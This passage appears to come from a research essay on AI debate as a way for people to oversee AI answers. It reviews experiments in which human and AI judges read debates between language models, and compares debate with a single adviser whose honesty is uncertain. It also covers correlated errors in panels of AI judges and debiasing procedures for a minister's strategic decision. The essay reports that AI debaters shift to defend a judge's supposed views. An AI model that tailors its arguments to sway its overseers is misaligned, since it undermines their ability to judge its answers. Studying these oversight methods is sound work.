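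One topic was supersonic aircraft. Judges first answered a general question about whether humans had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then answered a specific question by choosing between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. Someone who believes that no such aircraft ever flew will tend to choose the false statement. Across the human experiments, judges' general and specific answers were consistent in this way 67% of the time.

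Judges then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned one copy acting as a consultant, and chose again. Of the 92 people who read a debate, 41.3% were right beforehand and 57.6% afterwards (p = .028 after a correction for running many tests). Of the 80 who questioned a consultant, 51.3% were right beforehand and 48.8% afterwards. This is reasonable evidence that debate helped, but weaker evidence that it helped more than consultancy did. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Groups of this size could also easily finish nine points apart by chance.

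The 45 people who started the debate condition with the wrong general belief are the closest match to the judges this section is about. Nine of them (20%) chose the correct specific statement before the debate, and 20 (44%) did afterwards. That improvement is large but not statistically significant on its own after correction, and more than half of them were still wrong. Among the 47 who started with the right general belief, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%.

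Judges' average confidence rose from 58 to 68 with debate and from 57 to 73 with consultancy, even though consultancy did not improve accuracy. Becoming more confident was therefore a poor sign that a judge had learned something. After a debate, however, the more confident judges were right more often. In a pooled sample of people who had read a debate, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those whose confidence was at least 75.

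Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them. If a statement labelled "true" is ambiguous, some reasonable judges would count as wrong both before and after the debate, so ambiguity is more likely to affect the accuracy measured at each point than the change between them.

### Fewer harmful reversals, but no more corrections

Accuracy can rise because judges correct more of their errors or because they abandon fewer correct answers (harmful reversals). The published percentages imply these counts:

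| Study | Procedure | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| COVID-19 | Consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Science and technology | Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Science and technology | Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debates corrected judges who started out wrong no more often than a single adviser who was right about half the time did. Debate did better only because it overturned fewer correct answers, about half as many in the COVID-19 study and a quarter as many in the other study. Its numbers are small, but the two teams found the same pattern with different topics, models and judges.

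In the COVID-19 study, the drop in harmful reversals was clearest among mainstream judges, who made them in 8.6% of all debate sessions and 22.9% of all consultancy sessions. Sceptics' patterns did not differ significantly between debate and consultancy.

Judges who were sure of a wrong answer were the hardest to correct. Debate corrected 61.5% of wrong answers held with a confidence of 40 or less, but only 33.3% of those held with a confidence above 70. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the latter, but its advantage over debate could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also found smaller gains among confident judges, but the difference was not statistically significant. If these results carry over to a minister who is 80% sure of a mistaken forecast, debate would probably fail to correct him, even if his career did not depend on the forecast.

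A consultant's effect depends heavily on which side it argues, which the equal correction rates don't show. In the COVID-19 study, a consultant arguing for the correct answer corrected 75% of the judges who started with the wrong one. When the consultant argued for the judge's wrong answer, only 19% of judges switched to the correct one. Debate corrected 45%. An honest adviser therefore corrects errors better than a debate does, and the reason to use debate is that we may not know whether the adviser is honest.

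The study's figures show roughly how honest an adviser would have to be. Judges finished with the correct answer in 83.9% of sessions with a consultant who was right and in 37.4% of sessions with one who was wrong. If q is the share of questions on which the adviser argues for the right answer, then

accuracy with one adviser = 83.9% × q + 37.4% × (1 − q)

q must be above about 70% for this to exceed the 70.1% that judges reached with debate. The threshold is approximate, partly because the debates had more careful judges and partly because people would trust an adviser more if they knew it was right nine times in ten. The minister has almost no record from which to estimate q on C's intentions.

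### Related questions and votes

A correction would be more valuable if it also changed the judge's related beliefs. A minister who learned from a debate that C had once staged a false withdrawal might then interpret C's other signals differently. Carro and colleagues tested for this effect by having 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer another on the same topic. For example, people who had read the debate about American policy could be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

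Among judges who answered a new question after the debate, 50.6% had been right about their first question beforehand, and 58.4% were right about the new one. This does not establish that the benefit of debate transfers to a new question, although Carro and colleagues describe it that way. The 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 67%). They note that it was very close to the 57.6% among people who answered the same question twice, but the uncertainty range for the difference was −15 to +13 points, so the study could have missed the loss of a good part of the benefit.

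Human judges were most accurate when their votes were combined. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. The members never met, and the researchers combined their votes afterwards. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = .028). Weighting added little, since the two methods differed by only two groups out of 72 after the debate.

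Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the advantage of voting. If three judges are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, a majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

Voting is right about 65% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, and about 43% when each is right 45% of the time. It therefore makes a group more accurate than its members only if they do better than chance. In the groups where most members started with the wrong general belief, weighted voting was right 19% of the time before the debate and 44% after it. A cabinet whose members all hold the same mistaken theory of C would be in this position, and their errors would also not be independent.

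In a separate condition, small groups read a debate and then discussed it online for up to ten minutes. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### AI judges did not improve reliably

If debate is used to supervise large numbers of AI answers, many of the judges will have to be AI models. Both teams tested AI judges and got different results.

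Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the personal details of each of their human judges, including age, politics and views on COVID-19, and told it to judge as that person. After debates, these persona judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. The human judges scored 70.1%. Without a persona, GPT-4o scored 69.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, scored 70.7%.

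Rahman and colleagues see promise here for supervising AI systems, but the persona judges did not simulate people very well. An accurate simulation would repeat the person's mistakes and so score about 70%, as the human judges did, rather than 78%. The persona judges reached the same verdict as the matching human in 66% of debates, not much more than the 61% or so expected at those accuracy rates if their errors were unrelated. A ministry that rehearsed a debate on a simulated minister would therefore learn little about how the real one would err.

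Carro and colleagues tested AI judges with and without a general belief added to their instructions. The table shows how often four of these judges were right before and after a debate.

| AI judge | No belief in its instructions | Wrong belief in its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
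| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 6.1% → 7.6% |

Among judges whose instructions gave them no belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and it became less accurate when given a wrong belief. Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% accuracy without an instructed belief, which is no better than guessing. The models without instructed beliefs mostly knew the answers already, so they could learn little from the debates but could still become confused. None of these judges is among the strongest models of late 2026, but stronger models would probably also know more of the answers beforehand.

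With a consultant, Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a wrong belief became more accurate (11% to 21%) and those with a right belief became less accurate (92% to 75%), as if the model deferred to the consultant. Debate instead pushed both groups slightly further towards the belief they already had. These shifts were small enough to be chance, but they were larger and statistically significant when the judges answered a related question afterwards. A debate always gives an AI judge arguments for its own side. But the instructions asked the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so some may have kept their assigned belief only because they were playing a role.

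Results from panels of AI judges raise a more general doubt about whether debate corrects wrong beliefs. Panels of three or seven models read a debate, discussed it and answered again. When every member was Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges gave in to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

| Panel | Outnumbered judges with a right belief who gave way | Outnumbered judges with a wrong belief who gave way |
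|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge Irving and colleagues' claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, but the evidence is not strong enough to settle that. When one analysis of panels with three copies adjusted for each side's confidence, the difference between right and wrong minorities was not significant (p = .22). Something specific to the instructions may also have made judges hold on to wrong beliefs more firmly. The pattern reversed in the mixed panels, but their members differed in both persona and underlying model, so the reversal is hard to attribute to either. It seems clear that outnumbered judges tended to conform. In panels of three copies that did not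 have to agree, 25% of them switched sides, compared with 8% of judges in the majority.

### Debates about questions with no correct answer

There is no answer key for how much danger one party should accept for another's sake. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports debates on 145 questions that also lack an answer key, mostly moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist realises that the military will probably use her creation for mass destruction and must decide whether to keep working on it. Four models took turns as debaters, and the only judge was a fifth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

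The researchers started with 300 questions and kept those on which all four debaters gave the same answer when the wording changed, treating this consistency as a sign of a stable belief. They then ran many debates and consultancies on each question, with different speakers on each side, but the judge's verdict on a question mostly stayed the same.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Average share of verdicts for the more common answer | Share expected if the judge tossed a coin |
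|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Debate, speaking in turn | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Debate, speaking at the same time | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

The last column shows the consistency expected by chance, calculated from the binomial distribution. It is above 50% because coin tosses rarely split evenly. The judge was far more consistent than chance, and more so in debates than in consultancies. Who argued for which side made little difference.

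Carro and colleagues (2025) conclude that the judge's own prior beliefs played a substantial part. That is plausible, but they never asked the judge for its view before the debates, so they could not compare that view with its verdicts. Some dilemmas may also have one side that is easier to argue. One question asks whether a student should look up answers on the internet during an exam, and a judge with no firm view beforehand might still find the case against cheating better every time. Either way, if a government ran the shipment debate ten times and got nine verdicts for sending the batteries, it would learn that its AI judge was consistent, but not whether the value judgment behind the verdicts was sound or whether A's voters shared it.

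The debaters also adapted to the judge. When the researchers told a model that the judge held values opposed to its own, it often chose to defend the judge's supposed view, which it seldom did when given no description of the judge. Models were more persuasive when defending the side they already favoured. Yet when GPT-5 compared single arguments without being told which model had written them or what that model believed, it rated those written against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Picking a debate's winner and grading its individual arguments could therefore favour different sides.

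Carro and colleagues found that models argue more persuasively for the side they believe, and take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But a model can believe something false, and it would then argue more persuasively for the wrong side.

### Who speaks last

The same experiment found that speaking order strongly affected who won. When models spoke in turn, the second speaker could answer the first one's latest argument and had the last word. Each pair of models met in 290 of these debates, so without bias the second speaker should have won about 145. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance could explain. When debaters write at the same time, neither has an extra chance to reply, and researchers can cancel any remaining order effect by showing the judge the same arguments in both orders.

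Carro and colleagues used this method in their 2026 study, so speaking order is unlikely to explain the gains of their human judges. The COVID-19 study used a fixed sequence in which one debater spoke, then the other, then the judge. Rahman and colleagues examined the effect of order only on AI judges, and found that it affected GPT-4o more than Qwen2.5-7B. None of these studies shows whether a person reading a debate favours the last speaker. The minister may well do so, since an unanswered rebuttal can seem impossible to answer.

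### What carries over to a strategic question

Neither experiment with human judges tested someone like the minister, whose belief that C will attack is firm, determines his answer and is part of his public record. Judges in the COVID-19 study had strong views that mattered to them, but most of the claims did not threaten those views. In the 2026 study, the judges' general belief bore directly on the answer, but they held it weakly. The judges in both studies were laypeople who answered in private and had nothing to lose by admitting a mistake.

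Carro and colleagues explain in the 2026 paper that this gap is hard to close because the subjects on which people hold their strongest beliefs, such as divisive political questions, often lack a correct answer. Experimenters can therefore seldom check whether judges with strong prior beliefs reach the right verdict.

Without a key, some of the results could still be checked in a ministry and others could not.

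| Result | Could A check it in its own debate about the shipment? |
|---|---|
| How often judges switch sides, and how their confidence changes | Yes, by asking before and after |
| Whether the order of speaking affects the verdict | Yes, by showing different judges the same arguments in different orders |
| How far judges follow a lone adviser, whichever side it takes | Yes, by assigning the adviser's side at random |
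| Accuracy and Brier scores | Only for the forecast under the policy that A adopts, and only after a year |
| Corrections and harmful reversals | No, because a change of mind is visible but its merit is not |
| Better value judgments | No, because no outcome would show which judgment was better |

The influence of a lone adviser is the finding most likely to hold for officials too, because it does not depend on who was right. In the COVID-19 study, judges switched sides in 60% of the consultancies where the adviser opposed them and 14% of those where it agreed with them. Officials would probably switch less often on subjects they know well. But a minister who hears only one system argue about B's radars is in much the same position as those judges, and a ministry could measure the effect on its own staff without knowing anything about C's plans.

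Judges changed their answers in 26% of debates and 37% of consultancies in the COVID-19 study, and in 25% and 43% in the 2026 study. Both studies had an answer key, so we can see that debate protected judges from bad advice. This is debate's main advantage, but it is harder to carry over to a ministry that has no answer key. If its officials changed their minds less often after debates, the ministry could not tell whether debate had protected them from error or given them better excuses for keeping their opinions.

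Debate may also protect judges less on forecasts, because the debater on the wrong side can cite real evidence too. In the COVID-19 study, that debater had to rely on misleading web pages, while its opponent could cite sound research. In the 2026 study, the correct facts were probably in the debaters' training data. On whether C will attack, both debaters can cite real troop movements, speeches and precedents.

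## Which procedures make judges harder to sway?

A ministry can change how its minister reads a debate and gives his verdict, even though it cannot check that verdict against C's true intentions. Psychologists and intelligence agencies have devised several procedures for keeping judgments close to the evidence. Researchers have tested some of them on politicians and analysts in surveys and training exercises, with mostly disappointing results.

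A good procedure should reduce the influence of weak arguments on a judge without reducing that of strong ones. Making the judge harder to sway is not enough, because a minister who ignored both debaters would be impossible to sway but would learn nothing from the debate.

### Making judges give reasons

Someone who expects to explain a judgment to a critic has a motive to look for its weak points first. Christensen and Moynihan tested whether this expectation reduces bias in 889 Danish city councillors and 2,109 members of the public. They adapted the task Baekgaard and colleagues had used for schools, asking about two providers of elder care instead. Some of the participants who saw the providers labelled public and private also learned beforehand that they would have to write an argument for someone who thought the other provider was better.

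The table gives the estimated share of correct answers among people whose attitudes to private provision conflicted with the figures as much as possible, and among those whose attitudes matched them as much as possible.

| Group | Reasons required? | Correct when the result was unwelcome | Correct when it was welcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | No | 57% | 92% |
| Politicians | Yes | 44% | 98% |
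| Public | No | 32% | 83% |
| Public | Yes | 47% | 81% |

Having to give reasons widened the gap between welcome and unwelcome results from 35 to 54 points among politicians. Among the public, it narrowed the gap from 51 to 34 points, but that change was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant.

Less effort does not explain why the politicians became more biased. In a separate experiment, 718 councillors clicked on boxes to see results for a public and a private school. Those who had to justify their choice opened no more boxes than the others but spent 21% longer looking at the contents.

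Christensen and Moynihan suspect that politicians learn on the job to defend a position. The increase in bias came from councillors who had held office for at least five years, while those first elected a year earlier showed no effect. Experienced councillors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when these suited them and to argue from something else, such as the likely training of the staff, when they did not. The members of the public who were most interested in politics behaved least like the politicians, which counts against the alternative explanation that people who care a lot about politics react this way whether or not they hold office. The study was not designed to separate these explanations, so the comparisons are only suggestive.

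A minister has had years of the same practice. Requiring him to publish a defence of his verdict on the shipment would help parliament hold him to account, but it might make the verdict worse.

The timing of a requirement to defend a position may matter. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, randomly assigned Americans to argue for or against a real ballot proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading four pieces of information, people assigned to argue in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than people assigned to argue against it. The difference was nearly 12% among those who knew their side before reading. A ministry could therefore ask for the minister's estimate before anyone asks him to defend it. The benefit may be small, since ministers know they will have to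 defend whatever they decide.

### Considering the opposite

A judge can also try to imagine that the evidence had come out the other way. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this in two experiments, one on how people assess new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Some participants were told to consider the opposite, and others received materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

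This is plausible because people who already think they are being fair don't know what to change when someone tells them to be fair. Considering the opposite gives them something specific to do. Suppose the minister dismisses satellite images of C's empty fuel depots because the images are a week old. He can ask whether he would also have dismissed week-old images of full depots. If not, the age of the images was probably an excuse.

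Later results are mixed. In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task* (2025), people trained to think in opposites were significantly better at discovering the hidden rule in a puzzle, but few people have a stake in what such a rule turns out to be. In a preregistered experiment on confirmation bias, participants who considered the opposite favoured their existing views when judging evidence about as much as the control group did.

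In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024), a high starting figure inflated people's ratings of a supplier, and considering the opposite only partly corrected them. People who used this technique put their likelihood of using the supplier again at 68%, compared with 74% for those who did not.

Even when the technique works, it may not improve how people weigh evidence. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of research on reducing bias, raises the possibility that people who imagine a second answer simply average it with their own.

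Suppose the minister puts the chance of an attack at 80%, imagines a case for 40% and averages the two to get 60%. If the events he rates at 80% happen only 60% of the time, the change improves his expected Brier score from 0.28 to 0.24. If they do happen 80% of the time, it worsens his score from 0.16 to 0.20. Averaging helps overconfident judges and harms well-calibrated ones, whichever side has the better argument.

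An AI debate already presents the opposite case, probably in more detail than the minister could imagine it. So the instruction is most likely to help further if it makes him check whether he holds both sides' sources to the same standard. None of these experiments combined the instruction with an AI debate.

### Stating in advance what would change the verdict

A judge could set that standard before seeing the evidence. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) tested this in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?* with 2,000 Americans and nine disputed topics, including gun control, taxes and climate change.

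In an experiment described in UCLA Anderson Review's *Closely Held Political Beliefs Often Immune to Conflicting Information*, participants learned that the murder rate in the two largest cities with Democratic mayors was 6.7 per 100,000 people, then guessed the rate in the two largest with Republican mayors. The correct answer was 13.5. One group learned this figure and then said whether Democratic mayors' policies led to more crime. Their answers matched those of a control group that had not learned it. Another group said what they would believe if the figure were 13.5, and most gave answers much more sympathetic to Democratic mayors.

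Across the nine topics, people said that learning the facts would change their views considerably, but people who learned them hardly changed their views. The gap was largest when a fact did not suit the participant's politics.

The people who had answered hypothetically then learned the true figure and gave their actual opinion. They largely stuck to their earlier answer and showed little or no motivated reasoning on that question. But on a closely related question, such as whether criminal justice should put rehabilitation before punishment, their motivated reasoning was almost as strong as that of people who had made no prior commitment. A week later, much of it had returned on the original question too.

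The hypothetical answers may exaggerate how much the facts should have moved people, because considering three possible figures in turn may have suggested to participants that their answers should differ. Sticking to an earlier answer also doesn't prove that someone is reasoning better, since people like to look consistent. But the larger gap for unwelcome facts is hard to explain without some motivated reasoning.

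Tetlock's experts had also stated in advance how strongly an outcome would count against their theories, yet the hedgehogs changed their views by only about a fifth as much as their own odds required. Lilley and Wheaton's participants were faced with their earlier answers later in the same survey and had less to defend. The results suggest that an advance statement has the most effect when it is recent and specific.

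The minister might write, "If B's crews need more than six months of training, I will estimate that the shipment reduces the risk this year by 5 points instead of 15." If he promised only to "take training times seriously", he could decide afterwards what that meant. His staff should show him the statement again when he gives his verdict.

The judge would lose some flexibility, because the debaters may raise a good argument that he did not foresee. He could also set conditions that he is sure the evidence will meet. And if the debaters see his statement, they will have reason to argue only about the six months.

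### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies in the United States and Britain recommend a more elaborate procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), devised by Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations and the evidence, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst sets aside evidence that fits every explanation equally well, because it doesn't help choose between them. The preferred explanation is the one with the least evidence against it, even if others have more evidence in their favour. The analyst then checks how far the conclusion depends on a few items or assumptions, and notes what future events would confirm or contradict it.

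In the air-defence case, the table might look like this:

| Evidence | C will attack whatever A does | C will attack only if A sends the defences | C is bluffing and will not attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| C has moved troops to the border | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| C has protested about the shipment | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| C has offered talks if A stays out | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
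| C has called up reserves for six months | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |

The first two rows fit every explanation, so they should not affect the choice between them. Ignoring those rows could protect the minister from a debater who spends half its words on troop movements. ACH favours the explanation that C will attack if A sends the defences, because it is the only one with nothing against it.

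But ACH has no step to account for how likely each explanation was to begin with. Suppose C has often bluffed, so a bluff starts out four times as likely as an attack triggered by the shipment. Suppose also that C would be twice as likely to call up reserves if it were ready to carry out such an attack as if it were bluffing. Since none of the other rows distinguishes these two explanations, a bluff is still twice as likely, even though ACH ranks it lower.

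In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the method (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. A randomly chosen half received half a day's training in ACH and then used it. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew how large each tribe was and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a particular language, were in each. On the evidence, the most probable tribe was the Conda, at 46%.

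| Result | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Took account of how well each item distinguished the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier workings | 64% | 100% of the 16 analysts whose workings were clear |

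ACH made the analysts do more of the recommended checks but did not make them detectably more accurate. With about 25 people in each group, the uncertainty range for the three-point difference is roughly −24 to +29 points, so the trial could have missed a substantial benefit or harm. Most of the ACH group also departed from the method. Only five of the 25 counted just the evidence against each tribe, and most of the others added up the evidence for and against. Adding up both may have been sensible, since it uses more of the information.

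Dhami and colleagues expected ACH to do no better on real problems, which are messier. That is a reasonable guess, but their task barely tested the method's intended benefit. The task named all four tribes, so nobody could easily overlook one, and no analyst had reason to want the man to be a Dengo. ACH might still help an official who has not thought of a second explanation for C's troop movements.

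Other tests offer little support for ACH. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) examined the probabilities that analysts gave in the same experiment. The ACH group's probabilities were less coherent (less consistent with one another) and marginally less accurate. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 people evidence from sources of varying reliability and again found that ACH did not improve coherence.

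A ministry could use the table without the scoring rule. The table quickly shows which evidence fits every explanation, and the minister could then apply Bayes' rule to the rest. This combination is untested, and someone would have to estimate the probabilities.

### Deciding in groups

Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested whether deciding in a group, as cabinets and committees do, corrects three individual tendencies that can push foreign policy towards conflict.

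- Reactive devaluation means thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it. A's cabinet might reject a joint troop withdrawal from the border that it would have welcomed if B had suggested it.
- The intentionality bias means assuming that harmful acts are deliberate. If one of C's drones crashed in B, the cabinet might rule out an accident too quickly.
- Risk seeking in the domain of losses means gambling to avoid a certain loss. A cabinet that expected B to lose territory might approve a dangerous operation that it would otherwise have refused.

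The groups were as susceptible to these biases as individuals. Groups with a leader did not differ significantly from groups that decided as equals, and diverse groups were about as biased as more uniform ones. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges "the idea of groups as a panacea for improving decision-making".

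This makes sense if most members share the bias. Discussion can bring ministers closer to the truth when one overestimates C's forces and another underestimates them, but when everyone distrusts proposals from C, it is more likely to supply extra reasons for distrust. Real cabinets may do better than groups in experiments because they have access to specialists and have worked together for longer. Still, the result gives no reason to expect a cabinet to correct a hawkish minister just because it has more members.

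### Panels of AI judges

Several AI judges could vote on the same debate, which would cost much less than convening a cabinet. Voting helps only if the judges make different mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured how often judges make different mistakes, using tests in which a model picks the better of two answers.

When one model voted several times on the same pair, its errors were strongly correlated. On a scale where 0 means that errors are independent and 1 means that the votes are always right or wrong together, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for one vote, though at that accuracy independent votes would not have helped either. A formula's predictions of a panel's accuracy were typically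 off by eight or nine percentage points if it assumed independent errors, and by less than one if it allowed for the correlation.

Yang and colleagues also combined models from different developers. These panels still did worse than they would have if the models' errors had been independent, at least when every model received the same instructions. This may be partly because models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

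A simple model shows the effect on a vote. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time. With probability r, all the judges give the same verdict, as if one had decided for all of them. Otherwise they decide independently. The correlation between their errors is then r, and

panel accuracy = r × 70% + (1 − r) × accuracy of an independent panel

| Number of judges | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
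| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% | 73% |
| 5 | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 91% | 79% |

If the correlation between judges is 0.7, adding four judges raises accuracy by about four percentage points, instead of the 14 expected if they were independent. The formula that fitted Yang and colleagues' data implies an even smaller benefit, with three judges right 70.4% of the time.

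Correlation also makes unanimous verdicts less informative. When three judges of this kind agree, they are right 93% of the time if they are independent, but only 73% of the time at a correlation of 0.7. In the second case, a minister should be hardly more confident in a 3–0 vote than in a single judge's verdict.

A ministry can measure how strongly models' errors correlate on past questions with known answers, then choose models that tend to fail on different questions. It cannot do this for C's intentions, because without known answers it can't tell whether agreement comes from shared knowledge or a shared mistake.

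It can test whether superficial features sway the judges, even without an answer key. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the better judges in the study, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the two answers. This is a further reason to run each debate in both orders and to distrust a verdict that changes. Meaningless padding also affected the judges, though it affected the stronger ones much less than the weakest.

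### Hiding party and country labels

If labels such as "your party's committee" or "C's foreign ministry" sway judges, the ministry could remove them. It might be enough to show the labels after the arguments, so that the minister forms a view of the reasons before his loyalties affect it.

Little and Nunnari's first study tested the second idea. Participants read reasons for or against a ballot proposition either before or after learning which party's politicians supported it. An endorsement from their own party influenced how they said they would vote more than twice as much as a reason in favour did. But its influence was no greater when they saw it before the reasons than after. The endorsement apparently served as a separate piece of information without distorting how people read the reasons, much as Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found with party leaders.

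Delaying a label may therefore change little, while hiding it completely could remove a large influence. But the study used propositions with supporters and opponents in both parties, so loyalties may have been weaker than they would be in a public dispute over the shipment.

Hiding a label also removes evidence. A report that C's tanks have no fuel means a lot if it comes from A's satellites, but almost nothing if it comes from C's defence ministry, which would want A to believe it whether or not it was true. A minister who could not see the source would have to give the report the same weight in either case.

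A compromise is to ask the judge for one estimate without labels and another with them. If the minister's estimate of the chance of an attack falls from 60% to 45% when he learns that his party opposes the shipment, he should be able to say what the party knows about C that he did not. The same comparison is easy with an AI judge, which can read the second version of a transcript without remembering the first. A minister may recognise his party's arguments even without a label. No published test shows whether asking for both estimates makes either kind of judge more accurate.

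### Measures without a direct test

Three other measures follow from evidence in earlier sections, but there is no direct test of whether they improve verdicts on strategic questions.

| Measure | Reason to try it | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a probability before reading | It reveals how far the debate moved the judge | The judge may become attached to the number |
| Limiting the length of arguments | Shorter messages removed AI's lead over coached human debaters | A false claim may take one sentence and its refutation five |
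| Separating forecasts from value judgments | A judge cannot so easily present a preference as a prediction | Forecasters may not know which details matter to the decision |

Many of Tetlock's experts misremembered their own forecasts, so a written record of the minister's estimate is useful even if it doesn't reduce bias. He should keep it private until he gives his verdict, because showing it to colleagues would slightly commit him to it. He should also write down separate probabilities that C will attack and that it will not. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Williams and Mandel in which probability judgments were more accurate when the question stated both possibilities. Just before writing the probabilities down, he could do two minutes of training against overconfidence, like Friedman's.

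A separate allowance for rebuttals might make a length limit fairer to the debater who has to correct a false claim. But debaters could use it to introduce new claims, so someone would have to enforce a rule against that.

Separating forecasts from values matters most when the minister knows what answer he wants. With the earlier figures (a cost of 12 and a harm of 100), a new shipment is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of an attack by more than 12 percentage points. A minister who expects a cut of 9 points but wants to send the batteries can say 13. If officials who don't know the threshold make the forecast, they can't aim for it. He could still get his way by valuing the harm to B at 140, since 9% of 140 is 12.6, which is more than the cost. But he would then have to say openly that he cares more about B than the first calculation assumed, and parliament could challenge that.
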